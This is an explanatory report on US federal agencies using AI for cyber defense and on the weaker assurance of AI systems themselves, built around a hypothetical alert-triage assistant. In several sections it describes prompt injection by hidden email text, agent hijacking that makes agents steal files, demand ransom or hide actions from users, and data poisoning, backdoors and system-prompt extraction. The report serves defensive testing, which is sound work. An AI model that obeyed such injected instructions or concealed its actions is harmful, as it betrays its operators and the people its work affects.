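# Federal agencies' use of AI in cyber defense and their weaker expertise in securing AI systems

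## What is the difference between using AI for cybersecurity and securing an AI system?

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect and investigate attacks on their computer systems. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that various kinds of AI have improved security software for decades, and that generative AI, which produces text or code, has recently expanded what defenders can do. Agencies also use AI systems for other work, and attackers can attack those systems too. Many officials, auditors and outside experts think agencies are much better at using AI for defense than at protecting the AI itself. That claim depends on a distinction between two activities that people often confuse.

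AI for cybersecurity means using AI tools to defend ordinary computer systems, for example by spotting intruders or finding software flaws. Securing an AI system means protecting its data, model, prompts (the text instructions the model receives), connections and actions from attack and misuse. That system may have nothing to do with cybersecurity. America.gov, a federal information portal that President Trump unveiled in September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models, and the White House expects to add passport renewal and Medicare enrollment, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The portal isn't a cyber defense tool, but someone still has to work out what a hostile user could make it do.

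A third activity, defending against attackers who use AI, is often confused with these two. GAO describes a February 2026 case, drawn from industry reporting, in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker got in with stolen credentials, on devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password). Better login security would have helped a great deal, and a defender can improve it without knowing anything about language models. A person can also attack an AI system without using AI, by typing a misleading sentence into an email that the system will read.

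### How NIST divides the field

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, has organized its draft guidance along the same three lines. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, label them Secure, Defend and Thwart:

- Secure is about the cybersecurity problems that arise when an organization brings AI into its operations. It takes in the AI systems, their supply chains (training data included) and the other systems and data they rely on.
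- Defend is about using AI to improve security work, and about the difficulties of doing so. The examples run from detecting odd behavior on a network to writing incident reports.
- Thwart is about resilience against attacks that AI makes faster, larger in scale or easier to launch.

The draft Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes for organizations to aim at. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues give separate considerations and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 under each of the three headings. An outcome such as keeping good logs can therefore matter under all three headings, but more under one than another. A roadmap on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) page *Artificial Intelligence* has much the same three aims.

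The draft's three areas overlap, though, and NIST illustrated its release by showing them as overlapping circles. Barbara Cuthill, who helped write the draft, said that "every organization will have to deal with all three." An AI tool for defense is itself an AI system, so it falls under both Secure and Defend. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list manipulation and sabotage of the tool among the challenges of Defend. Still, I think most practitioners would agree that running the tool well and finding out whether an enemy can turn it against its users are different jobs.

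Securing an AI system also doesn't ensure that it behaves well, since it can give a wrong answer and cause harm without being attacked. NIST plans to address security incidents and other failures separately in its incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

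Federal documents also use two sets of names for AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump issued on September 29, 2026, requires executive agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk reports that the new term covers the same technologies and that agencies need not revise older documents. NIST's project page for the Profile is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, while the draft keeps the old title.

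### An assistant that reads alerts and emails

A hypothetical agency's security team gets several thousand alerts a day from login records, laptops and the mail system, plus the suspicious emails that employees forward. The team buys an assistant built on a language model. The assistant ranks each alert or email, writes a two-line summary and proposes a response, such as closing the alert, quarantining the message or locking an account. An analyst approves or rejects the proposal. Megas and colleagues describe sorting alerts and suggesting actions during an attack as ordinary uses of AI in defense.

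Suppose the assistant's summary attributes a login from abroad to an employee's work trip. To use the tool well, the analyst has to know which records the assistant had access to, and whether they included travel bookings. She has to know that language models can produce false statements in confident prose, so that she checks the login record before closing the alert. She should expect a second summary of the same alert to differ, since generative models can give different outputs for identical inputs. She also needs to know which responses she may approve alone and what information she must keep out of the tool. NIST gives similar draft advice on a related task, using AI to review an organization's security program. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, users are responsible for checking the inputs, assumptions and outputs, and should review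 a tool's data-retention and confidentiality settings before giving it anything sensitive.

Now suppose an attacker guesses that a language model reads the agency's email. He sends a phishing email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the model that the message is an authorized test and to close any related alerts. Because the model receives both its operator's instructions and the attacker's email as text, it may treat the hidden line as another instruction. This is prompt injection, one of several kinds of attack on AI. The attacker places instructions in text that an AI system reads so that it acts against its user's or operator's wishes.

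To judge whether the trick would work, a tester has to trace every route by which text from outsiders can reach the model, then find out what the assistant could do if the trick succeeded. An assistant that can only write summaries poses less risk than one that can close alerts on its own. The tester must write attacks, vary the wording and run each version many times, because an attack that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. The result is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their aim, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable to the agency. When the vendor changes the model, the tester has to run the attacks again. Producing this kind of evidence through testing and review is called assurance.

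An assistant that is accurate on ordinary email can still be easy for an attacker to fool. Suppose the team tests it on 1,000 old phishing emails and it misses five, a miss rate of 0.5 percent. That may be a fair guide to how it handles email from attackers who know nothing about it. But an attacker who finds wording that fools the model 80 percent of the time can send it to every employee, and the test would not have revealed that weakness. The analyst's approval helps only partly, because the assistant's ranking affects what she examines closely.

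Within the government, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of testing. It tests models for "agent hijacking", a form of prompt injection against AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools with limited human input. At the January 2026 workshop, NIST staff said the center had built complete working attacks to see how difficult they were, then reported the vulnerabilities to three leading US AI companies, which had fixed them all.

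Even within NIST, sources differ in how much they emphasize the distinction between securing an AI system and ordinary security work. The same workshop's slides state that the controls for AI systems will "largely be similar" to those for any software, and CISA also says that fundamental security practices still apply. Megas and colleagues stress that AI behavior is more opaque and harder to predict, and that some vulnerabilities are inherent to the model or its training data. These positions are compatible. An experienced security officer can already restrict who logs in to the assistant and what it connects to, which limits the damage from a successful injection, but she cannot determine from those restrictions how often an injection will succeed.

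### Who does what

The agency's chief information security officer (CISO) runs the program that protects its information and systems, while its chief AI officer (CAIO) promotes and oversees its use of AI. Both share responsibility for the alert assistant, but either may not know how to test a language model against an attacker.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets government-wide policy on information security and on agencies' use of AI, and oversees their budgets. Under the June 2026 executive order on AI and security, the Secretary of Homeland Security is to consult OMB's director on the cyber defense of federal systems, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel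 office, sets qualification standards and hiring rules for much of the civil service, so it affects whether an agency can recruit the tester in the example.

NIST writes the security standards and guidelines for federal systems other than national security systems, but it does not police agencies' compliance. CAISI, its specialist AI center, evaluates models and works with the companies that make them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These evaluations are useful to agencies, but they cannot cover the mailboxes, permissions and instructions an agency later attaches to a model.

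The center's position has become less certain. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still sought comments later that month on a draft about evaluation methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

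CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies defend their networks and can issue directives that they must follow. The June 2026 executive order gave CISA more work on protecting government systems, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). GAO reviews what agencies have done from the outside, reports to Congress and makes recommendations that it cannot force agencies to adopt.

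### How an agency authorizes a system

Before the agency uses the assistant, a senior official must formally accept the system's security risk by granting an authorization to operate.

1. Categorize the system. The agency judges how much harm would follow if someone exposed the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable, and rates the harm low, moderate or high. The assistant reads employees' mail and influences which alerts get attention, so a low rating would be hard to justify.
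2. Choose controls. NIST publishes a catalog of security controls and a starting set for each rating. The agency adapts the set to its system and puts the controls in place. A control overlay is a selection from the catalog adapted to one kind of system, and NIST has been drafting overlays for AI.
3. Assess the controls. Assessors read documents, interview staff and run tests to see whether the controls work, then write up the weaknesses they find.
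4. Accept the risk, or decline to. The authorizing official weighs the remaining weaknesses against the agency's need for the system. The official may refuse, or approve with conditions, for example that the assistant may propose account lockouts but not carry them out.
5. Monitor. The agency keeps checking the controls and reconsiders the risk when the system or the threats change. A new version of the underlying model is such a change, even if the screen the analyst sees looks the same.

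NIST's full version has seven steps, because it counts preparation and putting the controls in place separately.

The process also applies to AI systems, but its value depends on what the assessors know to look for. At step three, an assessor may confirm that the assistant has proper passwords, encryption and logs without testing how it responds to a hostile email. The official at step four would then accept the risk of such an attack without anyone having measured it.

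Agencies may also miss some AI at the start of the process. Participants in NIST's working sessions reported difficulty identifying when a product contains AI, so a vendor could add a language model to a tool the agency already runs without anyone treating it as a new risk. Employees can also bring in AI themselves, a practice known as "shadow AI." In GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Agencies Navigate Tradeoffs Between AI Speed, Security*, Cheri Pascoe, who directs NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, warned that even in organizations with no formal AI policy, staff may already use such tools without the knowledge of the people responsible for securing them.

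## What must someone know to secure an AI system?

Much of the work is ordinary security. Someone has to patch the alert assistant's servers and manage its logins, and an attacker who steals an administrator's password doesn't need to know anything about language models. The rest belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, and of defenses against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is NIST's catalog of these attacks. It doesn't include ordinary break-ins, which older cybersecurity catalogs cover, but whoever secures the assistant has to deal with both.

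### Which ordinary skills carry over

Access control carries over best from conventional security, because an administrator's limits on what the assistant can read and do hold no matter how the model behaves. But an attacker can steer the assistant within those limits just by sending an email it has permission to read.

Logs help too, since investigators need a record of what the assistant read and did next. But a hijacked assistant closes an alert the same way an uncompromised one does, so the log entry may look normal. Agents' logs are also too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

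Patching an AI system is very different from patching ordinary software. A programmer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually correct the faulty code and confirm that the fix works. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and nobody can simply pick out the ones that make it follow instructions in a stranger's email. The vendor can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but either may make an attack succeed less often without removing the cause.

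Checks on a supplier's model can also miss hidden flaws. A team can use a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, to confirm that a model file is the one the supplier published, and can scan the file for malicious code. Neither check reveals what the model learned to do. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organizations may be unable to audit a model's weights for hidden flaws the way they often can audit open-source software.

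These shortfalls come from how the models work. Training data shapes a model's behavior, so anyone who controls some of that data may be able to influence what the model does. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it is secure. As in the phishing example, a language model can also mistake the content it reads for instructions. Attackers exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing commands into web forms, which the database then ran. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately, but today's language models have no equally reliable separation.

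Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so defenders adopt measures that appear to work.

### The main attacks and how to check for them

An evasion attack changes an input so that a model produces the wrong output. The usual target is a classifier, such as a malware detector. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. To check for evasion, a defender alters known malicious samples without breaking them and counts how many the detector now misses. She needs to know enough about machine learning to design the alterations and enough about malware or phishing to keep them realistic. She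 also has to tailor the attacks to the defense. Vassilev and colleagues describe one research team that got around 13 published defenses this way. Training a model on such altered samples makes it more robust but usually lowers its accuracy somewhat on normal ones.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. If the attack degrades the whole model, the drop in accuracy will probably reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. If the alert assistant's vendor retrains it on incoming mail and analysts' decisions, outsiders can influence its training data. A defender checks where each batch of data came from and who could have altered it, then searches for unusual clusters of examples. This requires skill in data engineering and statistics,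 and it may still fail. Researchers designed most backdoor defenses for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and some of those defenses proved ineffective on malware classifiers.

An attacker who can query a model may also recover pieces of its training data, determine whether a particular person's record was in that data, or copy aspects of the model itself. The attacker may also extract the operator's hidden instructions. In some tests on certain models, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 percent of those instructions. One way to check for leaked training data is to plant canaries, which are invented and easily recognized records, in the data and see whether the finished model reveals them.

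The main formal protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which in this formula gives a factor of about 300 million. Such worst-case bounds can badly overstate the real leakage, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it with test attacks as well. Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Choosing ε and interpreting the tests requires a privacy statistician.

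To defend against prompt injection, a defender must first establish who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user typing into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who puts text where the system will read it, as with the hidden line in the phishing email. The attacker may want to disable the system, make it give false answers or have it send him private data. As with the alert assistant, the defender maps the routes in and the possible actions, then tests the system by attacking it with its owner's permission, which is called red teaming. She also needs to understand system design. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions.

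Finally, someone may tamper with a component before the agency receives it. Large training datasets are often lists of web addresses, so a person who buys an expired address can replace the content there. Backdoors in a ready-made model can survive later training, including safety training. An attacker can also prepare a model that appears harmless at full size but turns harmful when compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A defender must know how to check the supplier's records and hashes, as a supply-chain specialist would, and then test the behavior of the exact version she will run.

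### Testing the alert assistant

Suppose the hypothetical agency wants to let its assistant close low-priority alerts without asking an analyst. The tester first lists what the assistant can read and do. It can read alerts, forwarded emails, login records and the staff directory. Outsiders write the emails and control parts of the login records, such as the username entered in a failed login. So she can't treat the agency's own records as entirely safe text.

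She then writes down the harm that each permission allows and what will count as a successful attack.

| Permission | Possible harm | A test attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Write summaries | An analyst approves the wrong response | The summary describes a malicious email as safe |
| Rank alerts | A real intrusion waits for hours | A planted serious alert drops out of the top 50 |
| Close low-priority alerts | Nobody looks at the intrusion | The assistant closes the planted alert |
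| Search the staff directory | An attacker obtains personal data | Directory data appears in something that leaves the agency |

The attacks have to match these harms. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents. Attacks that tried to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never succeeded, but attacks that tried to make it falsify content succeeded in 45 percent of trials. A tester who tried only the first kind would have passed an assistant that might still write false summaries. She should start with published attacks, which take little effort to run, then write new ones for this assistant and revise them based on its responses. She should also set aside some scenarios for the final measurement, so that she doesn't score her attacks on the cases she used to develop them.

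Say she runs 40 scenarios 25 times each, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, for an attack success rate of 1 percent. If the 10 successes came from 10 different scenarios, the assistant has a small weakness in many places. If they all came from one scenario, she has found an email that works 40 percent of the time, and an attacker would need only that email.

She should also measure how well the assistant does its normal work during an attack, because an assistant that stops sorting alerts properly helps an intruder even if it never follows his instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of injection tests for agents, attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4 percent of runs, but its score on the users' own tasks fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent.

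Next she limits what a successful attack can do. The agency might let the assistant close only alerts that contain no text from outsiders and leave the rest to an analyst. It can also add filters around the model. In Anthropic's own tests of its Claude Opus 4.5 model in a web browser, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0 percent for the model alone to 1.4 percent. After each change, the tester measures again, using attacks adapted to the new filter.

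She repeats the work whenever the vendor changes the model, or the agency changes the assistant's instructions or connects it to something new. A newer model may be no safer. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes test results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about as easy to attack as GPT-5.5, and the other GPT-5.6 versions were easier to attack than Sol. An agency that switched to one of those other versions to save money might weaken its assistant without noticing.

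### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A 1 percent success rate can be enough for an attacker, because email costs almost nothing to send. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent and 500 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. The attacker's chance passes 50 percent at the 69th email. If the agency cuts the success rate to 0.1 percent, he still has a 39 percent chance over 500 emails.

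Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose an attack works 2 percent of the time against half of all assistants and never against the other half. The average rate is 1 percent, but 500 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant succeed only about half the time, because repetition doesn't help against the assistants that are immune. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. A very strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with 100, compared with about 99 percent if the 100 attempts had been independent.

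An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed attack text and then with text that the attacker revised for up to 64 attempts per task. Against GPT-5.5, the fixed text succeeded on 0.49 percent of tasks and the revised text on 65 percent. At the fixed-text rate, 64 independent attempts per task would have succeeded on about 27 percent. Defenders can adapt too, such as by blocking a sender after the first few suspicious emails. The formula shows why small success rates matter, but because both sides adapt, testers should measure repeated attacks directly.

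### CAISI's agent-hijacking evaluation

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, is a good example of how to test whether AI agents can be hijacked. The center tested agents that ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. It used AgentDojo, an open testing framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging tool Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and encountered data containing instructions to carry out a harmful task. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful task.

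CAISI's staff fixed bugs in the framework and added harms it lacked, including running a program from an untrusted address, stealing files in bulk and sending personalized phishing emails. With red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, they then wrote attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target system.

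The center also looked at five attack tasks separately. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most severe was stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time with a single attempt and 80 percent with 25 attempts. Results varied widely by task, so an official who saw only the average could not tell which permission to remove. Tricking the agent into running a malicious script was easy and dangerous, while stealing data worked less often but would do serious damage.

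These percentages come from a model that is now two years old, so they can't be used to judge what agencies buy today. The method remains more relevant, and the jump from 11 to 81 percent still clearly shows that results depend on how hard the tester tries.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer figures come from a large public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, with CAISI among the partners. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, similar to the alert assistant, a spoofed marketing email makes an email assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and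 leave it out of its summary.

Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so they had an easier job than most real attackers. Still, the best model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results. Attacks that beat it also worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that resistance to attack did not rise uniformly with capability, so an agency can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

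Models released in 2026 do better on some tests. The results Schneier quotes come from an attack benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 was the most robust model. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tried "near-target" attacks, which aim for a wrong result close to the agent's real task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used AI attackers that kept searching for a weakness. Its strongest attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was also the most robust defender.

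| Model | Source | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | *On Task, Off Track* | 3.4% on one attempt, 7.5% within three |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *On Task, Off Track* | 13.7% on one attempt, 32.4% within three |
| Gemini 4 Argon | *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* | 13% with 150 queries, 34% with the largest budget |

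The rows use different attacks and goals, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show how much one model's score can vary between tests. A single attack on Opus 5 is 17 times as likely to succeed in one test as in the other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports another figure for Sol from OpenAI's own tests, a 3.77 percent average for indirect attacks.

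### Why a passed test is not proof

Opus 5 also has a perfect score in Anthropic's tests of browser agents, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a real improvement, and an agency choosing a model should give it weight. Even so, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with weaknesses in up to about 2.3 percent of all scenarios, at the 95 percent confidence level. Attackers also look for the scenarios that the tester left out, rather than choosing at random.

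Whether a model passes a security test may also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th attempt. A vendor could truthfully cite the first result to an agency that plans to use the model in the second setting.

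Some low attack success rates are errors. In *INFUSE*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to succeed only 3.2 percent of the time because a spending limit had cut the runs short. An assessor who receives a low rate needs to ask how many runs finished, who wrote the attacks, and whether the writers could revise them.

A test can prove that an attack works, but not that every other attack fails. There are too many possible sentences to try them all, and nobody has a mathematical proof that the untested ones are safe. The authorizing official therefore learns very little from "the assistant passed" and more from a statement such as "two experienced testers spent three weeks attacking this version, with these permissions, and couldn't get it to close an alert."

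### The skills this takes

NIST's catalog lists attacks and mitigations rather than job skills, but the checks above imply a fairly clear set:

- Conventional security: setting permissions, keeping useful logs, patching the surrounding software and checking suppliers.
- System mapping: tracing how outside text reaches the model and what the model's output can set off. An experienced security architect should be able to learn this quickly.
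- Adversarial testing: inventing attacks, revising them after each failure and knowing when published ones are out of date.
- Experimental statistics: separating development cases from test cases, repeating trials, and spotting when an average hides one serious weakness.
- Machine learning: understanding how training, later adjustments and compression change a model's behavior, and how poisoning and evasion exploit that.
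- Data and privacy analysis: establishing where data came from and measuring what a model reveals about it.
- Risk judgment: deciding which success rate is acceptable for which permission, and refusing the permission if nobody can measure the rate.

Few people have all of these skills, and an agency doesn't need them all equally. An agency that trains its own fraud detector needs deep machine learning and privacy skills. If it buys a finished assistant instead, it can leave some of that work to the vendor, although it should ask for evidence of the work. It still needs people who can map and attack the assistant as installed.

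## How strong is the evidence that agencies are weaker at securing AI than at using it?

The evidence is fairly good that federal agencies adopt AI faster than they test and protect it. The evidence is much weaker that their staff are more skilled at using AI for defense than at securing AI systems. A lack of testing does not necessarily reflect a lack of skill, since an agency may leave its AI alert assistant untested because its testers are busy or because nobody asked them to test it. Nearly all the evidence consists of expert opinion and surveys in which officials describe their own agencies.

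### What experts have said

The concern dates back to at least December 2023, when a House subcommittee heard four witnesses on the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI itself. Swanson (2023) testified in *Considering DHS' and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* as chief executive of Protect AI, a company that sold security for AI systems. He listed an "educational gap" in AI security expertise among the main difficulties in protecting AI, and warned that it could leave crucial systems vulnerable. He also asked whether any company or agency could produce a complete inventory of the machine learning models it was using. His warning covered businesses as well as government, and he gave no figures for the missing skills.

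*Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the House Committee on Homeland Security's full transcript of the hearing. Another witness, Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM's consulting arm, urged CISA to give its own workforce more AI training. Alex Stamos of SentinelOne, which sells AI-based defenses, described a shortage of cybersecurity staff in general and hoped that AI would ease it. He argued that AI could help ordinary IT workers do jobs that once took rare specialists, such as working out what malicious code does. If he was right, AI makes defense easier to learn, which is one reason to expect agencies to be better at using AI than at securing it.

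All four witnesses worked for technology or security companies. They knew the attacks well but were poorly placed to say how many federal employees could handle them. Swanson and Taylor Moore also worked for companies that would gain if agencies decided they needed outside help.

GAO did broader work for its November 2026 technology assessment. Its staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in agencies, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They examined how AI helps attackers, how defenders use it, what difficulties defenders have using it, and which policies might help. These four topics did not include how well agencies secure their AI systems.

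GAO reports an "AI skills gap," which the experts named as an organizational obstacle for defenders who use AI tools, along with cost and the difficulty of fitting the tools into existing systems. This gap is in using AI for cybersecurity, where agencies are supposedly strong, and it applies to cyber defenders generally, including those in private companies. GAO's summary of its findings doesn't compare expertise in using AI with expertise in securing it, so citing the assessment as proof that one exceeds the other goes beyond it.

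The assessment is better evidence that assurance is lagging. GAO says AI cybersecurity tools are difficult to test, and its experts knew of no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defense. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. Without agreed measurements, even an agency with excellent staff has trouble showing that a new tool works, let alone that it resists attack.

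Some federal officials also describe a shortage of people, telling GAO that they had limited access to experts who could assess how AI systems perform, according to Collins (2026) in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*. Jennifer Franks, a GAO director and a contact for the November assessment, said in October that training is especially important as AI agents spread, according to FedScoop's *GAO cyber chief eyes workforce investments as watchdog does more with less*. These officials are closer to the problem than the 2023 witnesses were, but their claim that agencies need more expertise could be true even if agencies were equally weak at using AI and securing it.

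### EY's survey of federal officials

The most detailed numbers come from the consulting firm EY (2026). In August 2025, EY and the research company Market Connections surveyed 200 federal employees who make or influence IT decisions and are involved in AI or cybersecurity. About 60 percent worked for civilian agencies, and the rest for the Defense Department or intelligence agencies.

| What respondents said about their organization | Share |
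|---|---|
| Uses AI or machine learning in security operations | 65% |
| Has defenses against adversarial attacks | 47% |
| Validates and tests AI models | 44% |
| Complies with AI-specific security standards | 43% |
| Stress-tests AI systems for security weaknesses | 39% |
| Is very or extremely confident of managing AI-related cyber risk | 27% |

More respondents reported using AI than reported any of these ways of protecting it. EY doesn't publish the 130 AI users' answers separately, but we can use the totals to calculate the minimum share of them who did not report each protection. In the whole sample, 78 people, or 39 percent, said their organizations were doing stress tests. Even if all 78 used AI, the other 52 AI users, or 40 percent, did not report stress tests. By the same reasoning, at least 28 percent of AI users did not report defenses against adversarial attacks.

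Those minimums support the claim that use is ahead of assurance, but they depend on what counts as use. Most of the 65 percent were running limited pilots, and only 12 percent said their organizations had deployed AI widely. Because 21 percent said they had comprehensive controls against AI risks such as false statements, bias or misuse, a reader comparing only those last two figures could conclude that protection was ahead.

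How much protection a pilot needs depends on what it has access to. If an agency tries the alert assistant on a copy of last month's email, an attacker can do little with it, and thorough testing can wait. If the pilot reads live email, an attacker can reach it on the first day. EY didn't ask respondents which kind of pilot they meant, so the pilots that 53 percent reported could include both careful experiments and untested systems handling real work.

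The survey is weaker evidence of how well agencies use AI. Of the 130 users, 95 percent called AI very or somewhat effective at strengthening their cybersecurity, but EY combined the two answers, so that figure includes users who found it only somewhat effective. EY also collected no record of attacks caught or missed.

### The side-by-side question

Of the surveys, EY's tested the claimed gap most directly. EY asked respondents to rate their organization's maturity in "AI used for cybersecurity" and in "cybersecurity applied to AI" (securing AI systems), and the two areas tied.

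| Self-rated maturity | AI used for cybersecurity | Cybersecurity applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | 12% | 6% |
| Early stage | 49% | 56% |
| Moderately mature | 25% | 29% |
| Highly mature | 14% | 10% |
| Moderately or highly mature | 39% | 39% |

Slightly more respondents rated their organizations highly mature at using AI than at securing it. But twice as many said they had not started using AI as said the same about securing it.

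A tie in a sample of 200 could occur even if there is a real difference. Because the same people rated both activities, the uncertainty depends on d, the share of respondents who rated their organization moderately or highly mature in one activity but not the other. With a tie, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(d/200), or 7.6 points if d is 30 percent. The largest possible d is 78 percent, which would mean that nobody rated both activities as mature, and the margin would then be about 12 points. So if the sample were random, the survey would rule out a gap of much more than 12 points in self-rated maturity, but not a smaller one.

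The survey's wording may have hidden some of the difference. EY presented both activities as parts of "secure AI adoption," so respondents might have rated how safely their organizations had adopted AI for defense rather than how well they used it. Both ratings would then partly measure security and would tend to match. An organization can also have mature policies and budgets without having skilled people.

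*The dual imperative* (2026), EY's white paper based on the survey, gives the tie less attention. One heading refers to a widening readiness gap, although a survey taken once can't show a gap widening. EY reports that 61 percent of respondents were still at an early stage in both activities, but doesn't mention that the equal ratings are evidence against a difference between them. EY also says 65 percent of deployments are limited or at the proof-of-concept stage, but in its data, 65 percent is the share of respondents who use AI at all, and about four in five of those users were running pilots.

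### Answers that contradict each other

EY's survey results on AI use contradict each other. When EY asked whether organizations were using AI in security operations, 29 percent of respondents said no, though most of them said they planned to. Another question listed six security jobs, from threat detection to source code analysis, and asked which ones AI was doing. Only 5 percent ticked "We do not use AI for cybersecurity." If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent of respondents, or about 48 people, said no to the first but didn't tick that option on the second. On the second question, 69 percent said they used AI for threat detection, which is more than the share who said on the first that they used AI at all.

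About a quarter of respondents changed their position when the wording of the question changed, so a difference of a few points between two answers means very little. Such changes can have innocent explanations. An official may forget that her commercial malware scanner uses machine learning until she sees malware detection on a list, or she may answer one question for her own office and the next for the whole department.

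The lag in assurance remains despite the contradiction. If the 5 percent figure is more accurate, as many as 95 percent of respondents were using AI, and the gap between use and adversarial defenses grows from 18 percentage points to 48. The figures for defenses could be just as unreliable, since a respondent might tick "adversarial attack defenses" because her agency has a spam filter.

### What the 2026 surveys add

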